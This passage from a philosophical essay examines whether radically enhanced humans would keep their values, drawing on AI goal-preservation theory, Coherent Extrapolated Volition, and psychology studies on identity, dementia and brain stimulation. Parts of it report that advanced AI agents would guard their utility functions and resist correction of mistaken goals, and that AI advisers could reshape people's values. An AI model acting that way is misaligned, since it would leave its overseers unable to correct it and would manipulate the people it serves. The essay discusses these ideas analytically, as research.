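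Weir's case for conservative enhancement is the easiest part of the argument to resist. Weir assumes that people who value the links should keep as many as they can, but Parfit's hypnosis example shows that they can have good reason to give some up. Ines might prefer a procedure that preserved 40% of her traits to one that preserved 95%, if the traits she lost were the ones she disliked. Weir could reply that if Ines merely values patience and understanding, she has as much reason to want them in a stranger as in herself. But Ines wants to be patient with her own children, so she must keep enough links for the patient woman to still be their mother. She could preserve her attachments and let her memory and reasoning grow far beyond human limits, as long as greater intelligence did not itself weaken those attachments.

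## Would greater intelligence change what people value?

Ines loves her children, which gives her a good reason to protect that love. If an upgrade made her indifferent, they would lose a mother who looks after them, and she doesn't want that. The same reasoning applies to almost any aim, since people are less likely to achieve something once they stop pursuing it. This is the main argument that values would survive a large gain in intelligence, at least when nobody forces people to change.

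In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) predicts that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules that score how desirable each outcome is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests burning them instead. If the agent agreed, it would spend its future destroying what it now loves, so it has a strong reason to refuse. Omohundro expects such an agent to want more ability, but to study itself closely before changing itself and to spell out its goals so that later versions keep them.

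He allows for a few exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own goals, or might delete parts of a very large utility function to save space, though he thinks neither is likely. An agent might also choose to become vengeful and let others see it, to deter them from harming it. People bargaining with a superintelligence could be tempted to do the same, and they would remain vengeful afterward.

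### Karin's implant

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for agents that reason in a particular way. At each step in their model, an agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy, or rule for acting, that it will follow at the next step. A utility function u scores what has happened so far from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. An agent of the kind they call realistic values a plan like this:

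value = expected total of u_now(step 1) + γ × u_now(step 2) + γ² × u_now(step 3) + …

The agent uses its current utility function to score every step, including the steps it will take after it has changed. It predicts those later steps based on what the changed agent would do.

Suppose Karin is a nurse who cares only about how well her patients do, and by her standards each year scores 0.6. An implant would make her rate every possible year at 1. She would then stop going to work, and each year after that would score 0 by her present standards. If γ is 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so an endless run of years at 0.6 is worth 6. The table compares a realistic Karin with the two other kinds of agent in the model.

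| Kind of agent | Whose values score the future | Whose choices the agent expects | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future self's | Either self's | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present self's | The present self's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present self's | The changed self's | 6 | 0 |

A hedonistic Karin takes the implant because nothing could give her more pleasure. An ignorant Karin expects to keep going to work afterwards, so she sees no difference and might accept it by mistake. Only a realistic Karin has a reason to refuse.

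Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. At the first step, if a new policy would do worse in some situation the agent might meet, keeping the old one has a higher expected value, so an agent that always picks the best action will not switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

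The result fails if the agent cannot foresee how a change will affect its behaviour, or if it judges the future by the values it will have then. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification does, and they describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. It is the least realistic assumption for people, since nobody knows what a radical enhancement would do to them.

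The theorem also differs from the choice people would face because its agent already acts as well as possible, so it has nothing to gain from becoming more intelligent. People would gain from it, and might reasonably risk their values to become more intelligent. Suppose an upgrade would raise Karin's yearly score from 0.6 to 0.9 but has a one in ten chance of making her stop caring about patients altogether. Accepting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, compared with 6 for refusing. A perfectly realistic Karin would take the gamble for her patients' sake, even though she might stop caring about them.

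It is also not obvious that people should want to reason as the realistic agent does, since a bigot who protected his present values that well would remain bigoted for life. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent resists correction if its original goal was a mistake, and that an agent designed to learn what to value may modify itself to stop learning.

### Why people may not fit the model

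The model keeps an agent's utility function separate from its reasoning, so the agent could in principle reason better without changing its goals. Brains don't seem to be built this way. Each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are, and changing one can affect both abilities and feelings. People with Williams syndrome, for example, lack a small stretch of chromosome 7. Most have learning difficulties, and as children they tend to show little fear of strangers. If a small deletion can affect both how well people reason and whom they trust, an enhancement might too.

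Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a more general reason to think that values and intelligence go together. Any real situation offers too many possibilities to examine one by one, and values narrow the search to what is relevant. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to work out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen concludes that no physical system could compute a complete utility function for the real world. He adds that most human values are implicit, so people rely on them without being aware of it and could not list them all.

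This doesn't defeat the argument for protecting values. Ines doesn't need a complete utility function to refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to her children. But she can only protect the values she knows about, and an upgrade could remove an implicit one without anyone thinking to check. Engineers have the same problem, because they must identify a person's values to hold them fixed. More intelligent people might be better at identifying values, but somebody has to undergo the first enhancements before those people exist.

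Some of the brain's limits may be easier to lift than its evolutionary history suggests. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that evolution had to economise on energy, while people now have plenty of food and electric power. A brain that once would have needed too much energy to survive might therefore be an easy improvement today. This is a reason to expect that large gains in ability are possible, but it offers no assurance about values. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) thinks that amplifying human intelligence would probably reduce the risk of extinction, partly because the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends it as a way to avoid being killed by AI. Yet tsvibt also lists value drift among its problems, meaning change in what people care about that they did not choose and might not endorse.

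Values could also shift if only the speed of a person's thinking changed. To someone whose mind runs a million times faster than a brain, a one-minute conversation with an ordinary person would seem to last almost two years. The faster person might start with all their old affections and lose them through the long waits, which is one way Agar's prediction about lost attachments could come true.

Still, a person can change many opinions without changing what they fundamentally care about. Karin may favour a treatment because she thinks it helps her patients, then drop it when she learns that it doesn't. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, in which some values generate others, so that an observer can infer some of them from the rest. If so, a much more intelligent Karin might revise thousands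 of her derived values as she corrected the beliefs behind them. She might seem like a different person to others even if her basic values stayed the same.

Basic values seem to change too. For example, people take up running for their health and come to love it for its own sake. Ammann (2023) argues more generally in *Premise one* that values are malleable. The argument from goal preservation therefore explains why people would try to protect their values, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. With a gain in intelligence as large as parity requires, some change in basic values seems likely even if everyone involved tries to prevent it.

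### Choosing for someone with other values

People who expect a choice to change their values may struggle to decide whether to make it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom Blackford quotes at length, calls an experience transformative if it gives someone knowledge they could get in no other way and also changes the standards by which they judge it. Both features interfere with ordinary decision-making. *Choosing for changing selves I* contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and how much someone minds getting wet, with deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate. Adopting or emigrating may change what people value, so it is unclear which values they should use to decide.

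Whether Karin should choose enhancement can depend on how much weight she gives to her present values and to those she would have afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she now rates her present life at 6 and life at parity at 3, but after enhancement would rate her old life at 1 and her new one at 9. If she averages the ratings and both sets of values count equally, staying as she is scores 3.5 and parity scores 6, so she should go ahead. If her present values carry four-fifths of the weight, staying scores 5 and parity 4.2, so she should not. The arithmetic doesn't determine which weights she should use, and the 9 is a guess anyway, because she has no idea what parity would be like.

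Blackford thinks people may have to choose by the values they have now, as the realistic agent does, though those values can include a wish to change. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration, in which someone sets out to become a particular kind of person, and adventure, as when a young American travels round Europe to find herself. He thinks radical enhancement can for now only be an adventure, and a dangerous one.

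This seems right, though people who are open to change are rarely open to every change. A man may look forward to fatherhood altering his priorities and still be horrified at the thought of losing interest in his friends. He and his advisers need some way to tell in advance which changes he should accept. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. It adds that AI is increasingly able to affect how people's values change. An AI adviser built to satisfy people's wishes could do so by making those wishes easier to satisfy, and Karin's implant would be ideal for this purpose.

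### When a change is growth and when it is loss

One test is whether the person approved of the change beforehand, and another is whether they approve of it afterwards. A more ambitious test is whether they would approve if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned well and were more like the person they wanted to be. These tests can give different results for the same enhancement.

Lena is a doctor whose enhancement alters her feelings in four ways.

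- She has hated the family next door for years because she believes they poisoned her dog. She works out that they didn't, and the hatred goes.
- She loses interest in her brother, whose conversation now strikes her as slow.
- At her request, the engineers remove her guilt over a patient's death, which she believed she could not have prevented. The hospital's records show that she could have.
- Also at her request, they strengthen her sense of duty towards her ageing father. She now finds it a burden and wishes she had never asked.

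| Change | Does Lena approve beforehand? | Does she approve afterwards? | Would an idealised Lena approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops hating her neighbours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loses interest in her brother | No | Yes | No |
| Stops feeling guilty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feels a stronger duty to her father | Yes | No | Yes |

Approval beforehand protects Lena's grudge as much as her love for her brother. The same can happen in whole societies. Blackford suggests that if earlier generations had been able to predict the future, they might have blocked changes that most people now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos.

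If a change is acceptable whenever the person approves of it afterwards, then Lena's loss of her grudge is acceptable, but so is any other change that leaves people satisfied with it, including Karin's implant. Later approval still has some value as evidence, because the later Lena knows what her new life is like and the earlier Lena was only guessing. Her regret about the duty to her father is therefore some evidence against that change. Her contentment about her brother is much weaker evidence for losing the grudge, since the enhancement removed the feeling that would have made her object.

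The idealised Lena seems to get everything right, partly because the example supplies her answers. This test resembles Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that a very advanced AI should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, these idealised people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have more self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most existing humans, extrapolated in this way, would want the same things.

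Yudkowsky was thinking of humanity as a whole, so his requirement that people agree has no direct equivalent for one person. The rest of his account applies well to an individual. On his account, giving up the grudge is growth because Lena's hatred depended on a false belief and she would not want to hate innocent people. The account also explains how she can be wrong about a change both before and after it, as she is about her guilt.

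But a person who knows what a superintelligence knows and thinks as fast as one has more or less reached parity. The test therefore relies on an imaginary, radically enhanced Lena to judge whether radical enhancement would corrupt the real one. If great intelligence does make people lose interest in their slower relatives, the idealised Lena will have lost interest in her brother too, and the "No" in the table becomes a "Yes". The test then gives the same answer as approval afterwards and has the same faults.

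One way to avoid this problem is to idealise Lena less, by giving her the facts about the enhancement and time to think but not the extra intelligence. She could then judge the loss of her brother with her affection intact, but she might fail to understand some of the reasons for changing. Another way is to ask what the idealised Lena would want for the actual Lena, as a good teacher wants things for pupils with different interests. This helps only if the idealised Lena still cares about the actual Lena and what the actual Lena loves.

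*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge, randomly filled board in a mathematical game could end up blank. With enough learning, the hunter-gatherer might come to share the scientist's interest, but it is hard to see how this was his own wish all along.

The answer may also depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments. Someone who hears the arguments for a religious life before the arguments against it could end up with different settled convictions from someone who hears them in reverse, even if both have considered everything. Somebody has to choose the order before there is an idealised self to choose it. It is also hard to predict what a better-informed person would want, though this is perhaps a smaller obstacle. If de Font-Reaulx is right that values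 can be inferred from one another, an AI might make good guesses about what a better-informed Lena would want, at least where her existing values already suggest an answer.

None of this would matter much if there were objective values that every sufficiently intelligent being would discover and adopt. Growth would then mean getting closer to those values, no matter who approved. Blackford doubts that it is coherent to say values have authority over people regardless of what they care about. If he is right, people use the three tests to apply values they already have, and their choice of test also depends on those values.

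Of the three, approval by a better-informed but otherwise unenhanced self seems the most useful to someone deciding whether to go ahead. It lets people correct mistakes without having to trust a being whose loyalties are in doubt. A real drawback is that it will sometimes block an improvement that only a greater mind could appreciate. But people can usually reconsider an enhancement they rejected, whereas they may never want to reverse one that made them stop loving their brother.

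### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The moderate steps that Blackford and Brennan recommend work best when problems appear quickly, and less well when a problem takes years to develop or a small change to the brain causes a large change in what someone cares about.

More steps also mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose each upgrade has a 2% chance of damaging something Lena values, and tests detect nine out of ten cases of damage. The chance of undetected damage is 0.2% for each upgrade, but about 18% over a hundred upgrades. Splitting one large upgrade into a hundred small ones makes Lena safer only if each small one carries much less risk than the large one.

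People who have changed less could review each step, but much would depend on which earlier version of the person they used for comparison. Suppose a panel approves any upgrade that leaves Lena's values at least 95% the same. If the panel compares her with the Lena of the previous step, twenty approvals could leave her with as little as 36% of her original values, even though each change was small. If it compares her with the Lena of ten steps earlier, the same decline takes two hundred steps. Only a comparison with the original Lena limits the total change, but that would also stop her from outgrowing her mistakes. Reviewers could do better by asking why each value changed than by measuring how much, so that a grudge she dropped on good evidence would not count against her.

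Reviewers who have changed less also have to understand the person they are reviewing. Gita could not tell a good merger from a bad one by reading summaries of her delegate's plans, and Lena's old friends might be no better at judging her new reasons. If Lena were clever enough, she could persuade them of almost anything. They could probably judge her better by watching how she treats her brother than by listening to her explain it.

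Reversibility seems to solve many of these problems, since people can undo whatever they come to regret. But Lena does not regret losing interest in her brother, so she will never ask to have it back. The decision would have to rest with someone else, as the young Russian left his to his wife, or with a rule Lena accepted in advance. For example, she could agree to spend a month enhanced and then return automatically to her earlier state, with a record of the month. The earlier Lena, who still loves her brother, would then decide whether to become enhanced again. She would know far more than before, although she might not understand much of what her enhanced self had written.

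A month-long trial would miss effects that take longer to appear, and an enhanced Lena who liked her new life might try to stay in it. If ending the trial meant deleting the enhanced Lena and loading a saved copy of the earlier one, the enhanced Lena might regard this as her death and have some claim to refuse. Letting her keep her memories of the trial would be gentler, but remembering that she had been brilliant might itself change what she wanted.

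In *Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that uploads would have the same selfish desires as other humans, so anyone who became far more intelligent than the rest could dominate them. This danger remains even if enhancement preserves values perfectly, because a person can become a tyrant without a change in values. Dearnaley would either forbid most enhancement of uploads or attach conditions, such as giving up mental privacy, accepting changes that make them care more about others, or living under the close supervision of an AI that reliably serves human interests. For a society whose members differ greatly in intelligence, he wants an AI legal system at least twice as smart as the smartest upload.

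An AI like that could catch changes that human reviewers would miss. But it would need to be trustworthy before the first person reached parity, and it would need a standard for which changes count as growth. People would also have to let it decide which values they could keep or acquire, giving up much of the say in their own future that they had hoped to gain by matching AI.

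## What studies of real people show about change and identity

Nobody has reached parity yet, so we can't observe which values people would keep or acquire. But people do change through age, illness, injury and medical treatment. Psychologists have studied whether those close to them think they are still the same person and, to a lesser extent, the changes themselves. All these changes are small compared with parity, and other people's opinions can't settle whether someone has survived.

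### Which losses seem to change a person most

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, an accountant who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings, in which Jim either thinks and acts as he did before, or has lost his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that he is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 is the neutral point, even those in the last group only leaned, on average, towards saying he was no longer Jim.

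In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% each. Memories seemed to count mainly when they involved other people. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting to work. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for the same kind of deficit with celebrities.

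A smaller experiment tested changes closer to enhancement. Its 79 participants imagined meeting a friend they had not seen for 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter his true self. Becoming cruel scored 71%, compared with 39% for becoming better at planning ahead and 32% for becoming better at multitasking. Lena's friends might therefore accept a much cleverer Lena as her old self if she stayed kind. But no participant had to imagine a friend who could do a century's thinking in an hour, and a change that large might disturb people for reasons that don't apply to better multitasking.

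In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) report that they successfully replicated this research. People seem to apply the same standard to themselves. Molouki (2015) found that imagined moral changes disrupted people's sense of their own continuity more than other kinds of change did.

### Families who have seen it happen

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 people close to someone with a degenerative brain disease, usually their spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and self-restraint, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement. The table shows the average answers to three of the questions.

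| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (5 = completely) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (4 = all the time) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (higher = more) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The three diseases impaired daily life to a similar extent, so severity doesn't explain the different answers about identity. The researchers estimated how well each kind of change predicted those answers when the others were held constant. On a scale where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a very strong one, moral change scored 0.73 and loss of language 0.15, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

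The result for memory is tentative. The survey measured memory problems in more detail for the Alzheimer's patients, and among them alone, moral change scored a little over 0.5 and memory loss scored 0.28. With only 114 patients, the memory score could be due to chance, but a larger study might find that memory matters too.

The study also has weaknesses. The participants volunteered through online support groups, and about a fifth of those who started the survey did not finish it. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who felt hurt might have marked her husband down on both. Still, there is evidence of moral change beyond relatives' ratings. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, reports that people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia show less empathy in tests and often treat attempted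 harm as permissible.

Relatives who reported more moral change also reported that their relationship with the patient had got worse. Their sense that the patient had become someone else accounted for nearly all of this link. Perhaps people withdraw from a patient because he no longer seems to be himself, but he might also seem like a stranger because the relationship has broken down. The researchers tested this second explanation and found that it fit the data less well, but a survey taken at one point in time can't rule it out.

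People with dementia may disagree with their families about whether they are still the same person. In *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a review of interview studies, some caregivers say that the patient may become a different person altogether. The people interviewed for *Coming to terms with a changing everyday life with dementia*, who were diagnosed while still working, saw themselves as the same person and wanted to stay that way, though one of them, Lisa, realised that she could no longer be the person she used to be.

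Frontotemporal dementia may be a closer comparison for a great gain in intelligence than Alzheimer's disease, which Agar chose. Apathy and reduced empathy were among the symptoms that made patients with frontotemporal dementia seem like different people. An enhanced Lena who found her brother dull might show both towards him while still remembering their childhood perfectly.

### Change for the better and change for the worse

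The usual example of someone who became a different person is Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly coarsened after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) asked whether they would have said so if the accident had made him kinder. He had 140 people each read one of two stories. In one, an extremely kind Phineas becomes extremely cruel, and in the other the reverse happens. Participants then rated the change from 1 (he is still the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer exists). The average rating was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

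The difference is modest, and both groups leaned towards saying he was the same person. But the two changes are equally large, so their size can't explain the difference. This is a problem for anyone who uses the Gage case to argue that a big enough change ends a person.

Tobia also tested Parfit's story of the young Russian and his wife's promise. Of another 140 participants, half read Parfit's version and half read about a young man who wants to keep his land and grows more generous with age. Participants agreed more readily that the older man was the same person and could release his wife from her promise when he had grown more generous than when he had lost his ideals (averages of 2.85 and 3.63). Since the question combined identity with the promise, some people may have based their answers mainly on what they wanted to happen to the land.

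Novels about enhancement may draw on the same reaction. Tobia's example is *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability, exceptionally intelligent before he declines. One commentator sees the brilliant Charlie as his real identity emerging. Another describes his decline as a kind of death, even though he ends up much as he was before the operation. The operation also makes Charlie more selfish, so the change isn't purely an improvement.

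People seem to think that morally good changes reveal who someone really was all along. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two earlier experiments with 803 Americans. Participants again saw good changes as truer to a person's deepest self than bad ones, but the effect size was 0.20, down from 0.39 in the original, on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, researchers have found the same tendency among Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that there is a self.

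Lee and Feldman's second experiment matters more for anyone who would have to judge an enhanced person. Liberals thought that people who moved towards liberal views were expressing their true selves, and conservatives thought the same about people who moved towards conservative views. The effect was much larger than in the original experiment (0.35 rather than 0.04). A panel reviewing Lena's upgrades might therefore split along political lines over whether she was still herself, and both sides could be sincere. Asking the panel whether her values had changed, rather than whether she was still the real Lena, would give its members less room to substitute their own values for hers.

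### Whether people mean it literally

People may say "she's not the same person" when a friend returns from a year abroad, without thinking that the friend has died. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, suspected that participants in the earlier experiments were speaking loosely in this way. They gave 301 people Tobia's story about Phineas and asked Tobia's question. They also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two characters who debate the case. They excluded those who answered three or more, which left 268 participants.

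When asked Tobia's question, participants again saw the Phineas who became cruel as less like the same person than the Phineas who became kind. But when asked how many people the story described, 92% of those who read about the change for the worse and 93% of those who read about the change for the better said one. They also agreed that the man after the accident had grown up as Phineas did and had once had the opposite character.

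The researchers then repeated the experiment about Jim with another 183 people and analysed the responses of 171. The table compares the new results with the original ones. A lower rating means more agreement that he is still Jim.

| What Jim lost | Original rating | Rating in the repeat | Counted one person in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| Memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
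| Moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

People were still less likely to agree that he was Jim if he had lost his conscience, but they were no more likely to say there were two people. In the repeat, the difference between losing memories and losing conscience was also small enough to be due to chance. Schwenkler and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original finding, since the difference was in the same direction.

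This is strong evidence that the earlier studies were not measuring beliefs about numerical identity alone, but it is less clear what else they measured. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe discusses Tobia's result in terms of concepts that people can use either to describe something or to express a value. On this view, a wife could say that her husband is no longer truly himself and still accept that she is talking about one man. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that a loss of similarity cannot explain all the earlier findings and that people's answers partly reflect beliefs about identity. However, it acknowledges that its own experiment could not fully separate similarity from identity.

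The counting question may also make it too easy to answer "one", because each story follows a single patient through a single operation, and a participant could count bodies without thinking about minds. If the same people read about BioDave and DigiDave, many would presumably count two. The results therefore offer some support to people who expect others to see gradual enhancement as happening to one person, but none to those who plan to make copies. They also don't settle who is right, since the 93% who counted one person could all be mistaken, as an animalist or a follower of Schneider might say they were about Dave.

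### How well people foresee their own changes

Someone considering enhancement has to predict what they would be like afterwards, and people may be bad at predicting even ordinary changes in themselves. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, while others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older recalled, and they seemed to think that they had mostly finished changing.

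Quoidbach and colleagues recruited participants for most of their studies through the website of a French television show, so the participants were not a cross-section of humanity. A more serious worry is that people might remember more change than actually occurred, in which case their predictions could be accurate. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding would be easier to believe if it rested on measured rather than remembered change.

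Urminsky and co-authors later compared predicted, actual and recalled change in people's personality, values and performance. On average, people underestimated how much they changed, both when they looked ahead and when they looked back. This is evidence against the idea that the illusion comes from exaggerated memories of past change. Some of the measured change may be noise, however, because people who answer the same questionnaire twice will give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed.

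People also expected to improve and overlooked the ways in which they would get worse, although they remembered past improvements and declines more evenly. If candidates for enhancement make the same mistake, they will tend to overlook the changes that would make their families feel they had lost the person they knew. Hugo might correctly predict that he would become wiser and more patient, but never consider that he might also become cold.

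### How stable values are in adult life

People can misjudge how much they will change even if they change little. Psychologists who follow the same adults over time measure stability in two ways. One is whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so that those who care most about tradition at 40 still care more than most at 50. The other is whether the average changes. The average can change a lot even when the ranking stays the same. If everyone in a town came to value tradition more by the same small amount each year, the ranking would not change, but after thirty years the whole town might have different priorities.

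*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that those who held a value more strongly than others at the start mostly still did at the end. Surveys that compare age groups at a single time usually find that older people care more about tradition and security and less about excitement. Some of that difference may reflect when each generation grew up rather than a change in anyone's values.

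This somewhat supports the view that people can live for a long time without losing what they care about, but the stability may depend on things that enhancement would remove. Adults usually keep the same brain, and many keep the same spouse, friends and occupation for years at a time. A person who reached parity might keep none of these. Three years is also short compared with the sixty years over which Ana enhanced herself. And a questionnaire about how much someone values loyalty would not reveal that they had stopped loving their brother.

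### Stimulating the brain

Deep brain stimulation is among the closest things to a technical alteration of the mind that many people have experienced. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses deep in the brain, most often to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. In some patients, the pulses also affect mood or impulse control.

Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before brain surgery and again 18 to 24 months after it. The patients' movement and quality of life improved, but their social lives did not. Of 24 couples, 17 had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the surgery went back to work. In long interviews, some patients said that they no longer felt like themselves.

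The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell what caused the trouble. Parkinson's disease can affect mood and motivation, and so can reducing patients' medication, which doctors usually do after the operation. A marriage may also become strained because one partner no longer needs the other's care. Some patients may have felt unlike themselves because they were well after years of illness.

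Ethicists have nonetheless written a great deal about deep brain stimulation changing who people are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a critical lack of original studies to support such claims. They argue that much of the debate rests on speculation. They are right that a few striking, often-cited cases are weak evidence of how often such changes happen. But a shortage of good studies is not evidence that the changes are rare, and few of the existing studies were designed to measure what a patient's family would notice.

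One very unusual case raises the problem of which version of a person should decide. Leentjens and colleagues described it in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. Deep brain stimulation let a man with severe Parkinson's disease move acceptably well but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it, he was calm and thought clearly but was severely disabled. Doctors could not find a setting that avoided both problems. They judged him competent to decide only with the stimulator off, so they asked him in that state. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

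This is close to Lena's month-long trial, after which her earlier self would decide. The arrangement worked for this man in the sense that someone whose judgement the doctors trusted made the choice. But he was choosing between two conditions he had experienced, both well within the human range. The doctors could also recognise mania, but they would have no familiar diagnosis for a Lena who had outgrown her brother.

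### Living with an implant

Implants that read brain activity are newer, and less research has examined how they affect people's sense of themselves. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people with epilepsy who took part in the first human trial of a device that monitored their brains and warned them when a seizure was likely. The device gave advice and left the patient to act on it, much as Gita's delegate might if it only made recommendations.

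Some patients felt more confident and more in control of their lives, while the constant warnings reminded others of their illness and distressed them. One woman came to regard the device as part of herself. When the company behind it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, and she felt she had lost the person she had become with it.

Six interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and the device did not make anyone more intelligent. But the woman's case complicates the idea that a trial period is safe because doctors can reverse it. She had accepted the implant as a treatment, and she became estranged from herself when she went back to the way she had been.

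## Would competition force people to give up what they value?

The patients in these studies changed because of illness or medical treatment. People who tried to match AI might also have to change because of their rivals. If someone gets ahead by giving up hobbies or friendships, others who want the same work or territory may have to do the same, even if they would all rather have kept theirs.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, named this danger value erosion in unpublished notes in 2019, meaning the loss, through competition, of the things people value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes value erosion seriously but acknowledges that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress. Anyone who fears value erosion therefore has to explain why competition would start to work against people.

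### A change nobody chose

Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition forced people to give up what they valued when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farming drew more food from the same land, so farming societies could grow larger. They tended to win when their growing numbers led them to fight foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by agriculture. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. A band that refused to farm would probably have lost its land to neighbours who farmed.

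Assadi calls a future like this evolutionary, meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't bad by definition. Few people today would go back to foraging, and people who took up farming still loved their children and made music. But those things survived partly because nobody knew how to remove them. A landowner who wanted tireless workers with no attachments still had to use human beings. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists several inabilities that have protected human nature, including people's inability to hand over all their thinking to programs that aren't conscious.

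### Minds taken apart

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines what competition might do to minds that people can copy and take apart. The scenario he calls the mindless outsourcers unfolds in stages:

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
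3. Parts that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more and spread.
4. Uploads begin to rent abilities they used to have. They start with arithmetic and language, and end with an executive module that reads their goals and runs their lives.
5. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out.

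Competition could leave nobody conscious, even in an economy that is richer and more advanced than ever. Bostrom compares the structures that would remain to companies and states, which most people value only for the sake of the humans in them. He doesn't mind if silicon minds replace biological ones, as long as someone is left to benefit from the wealth.

Gita's delegate already works as an executive module, but Gita keeps the abilities it replaces. The outsourcers drop theirs to save the cost of running them, and it's uncertain whether this would be profitable. Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it. The most efficient bundle could then be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for human neurons. The scenario also requires the rented modules to lack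 consciousness, and nobody knows whether they would.

In his second scenario, all work and no fun, the workers stay conscious but lose everything they once enjoyed for its own sake, including humour, love, games, art and parenting. They spend their lives on repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. They might not be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises part of Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, mentions that selection would probably favour minds that like working, and leaves open whether happiness helps anyone to work harder. But a worker who learned to love this work would be in much the same position as Karin after her implant, pleased with a life that her earlier self would have refused.

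### Why people can afford music

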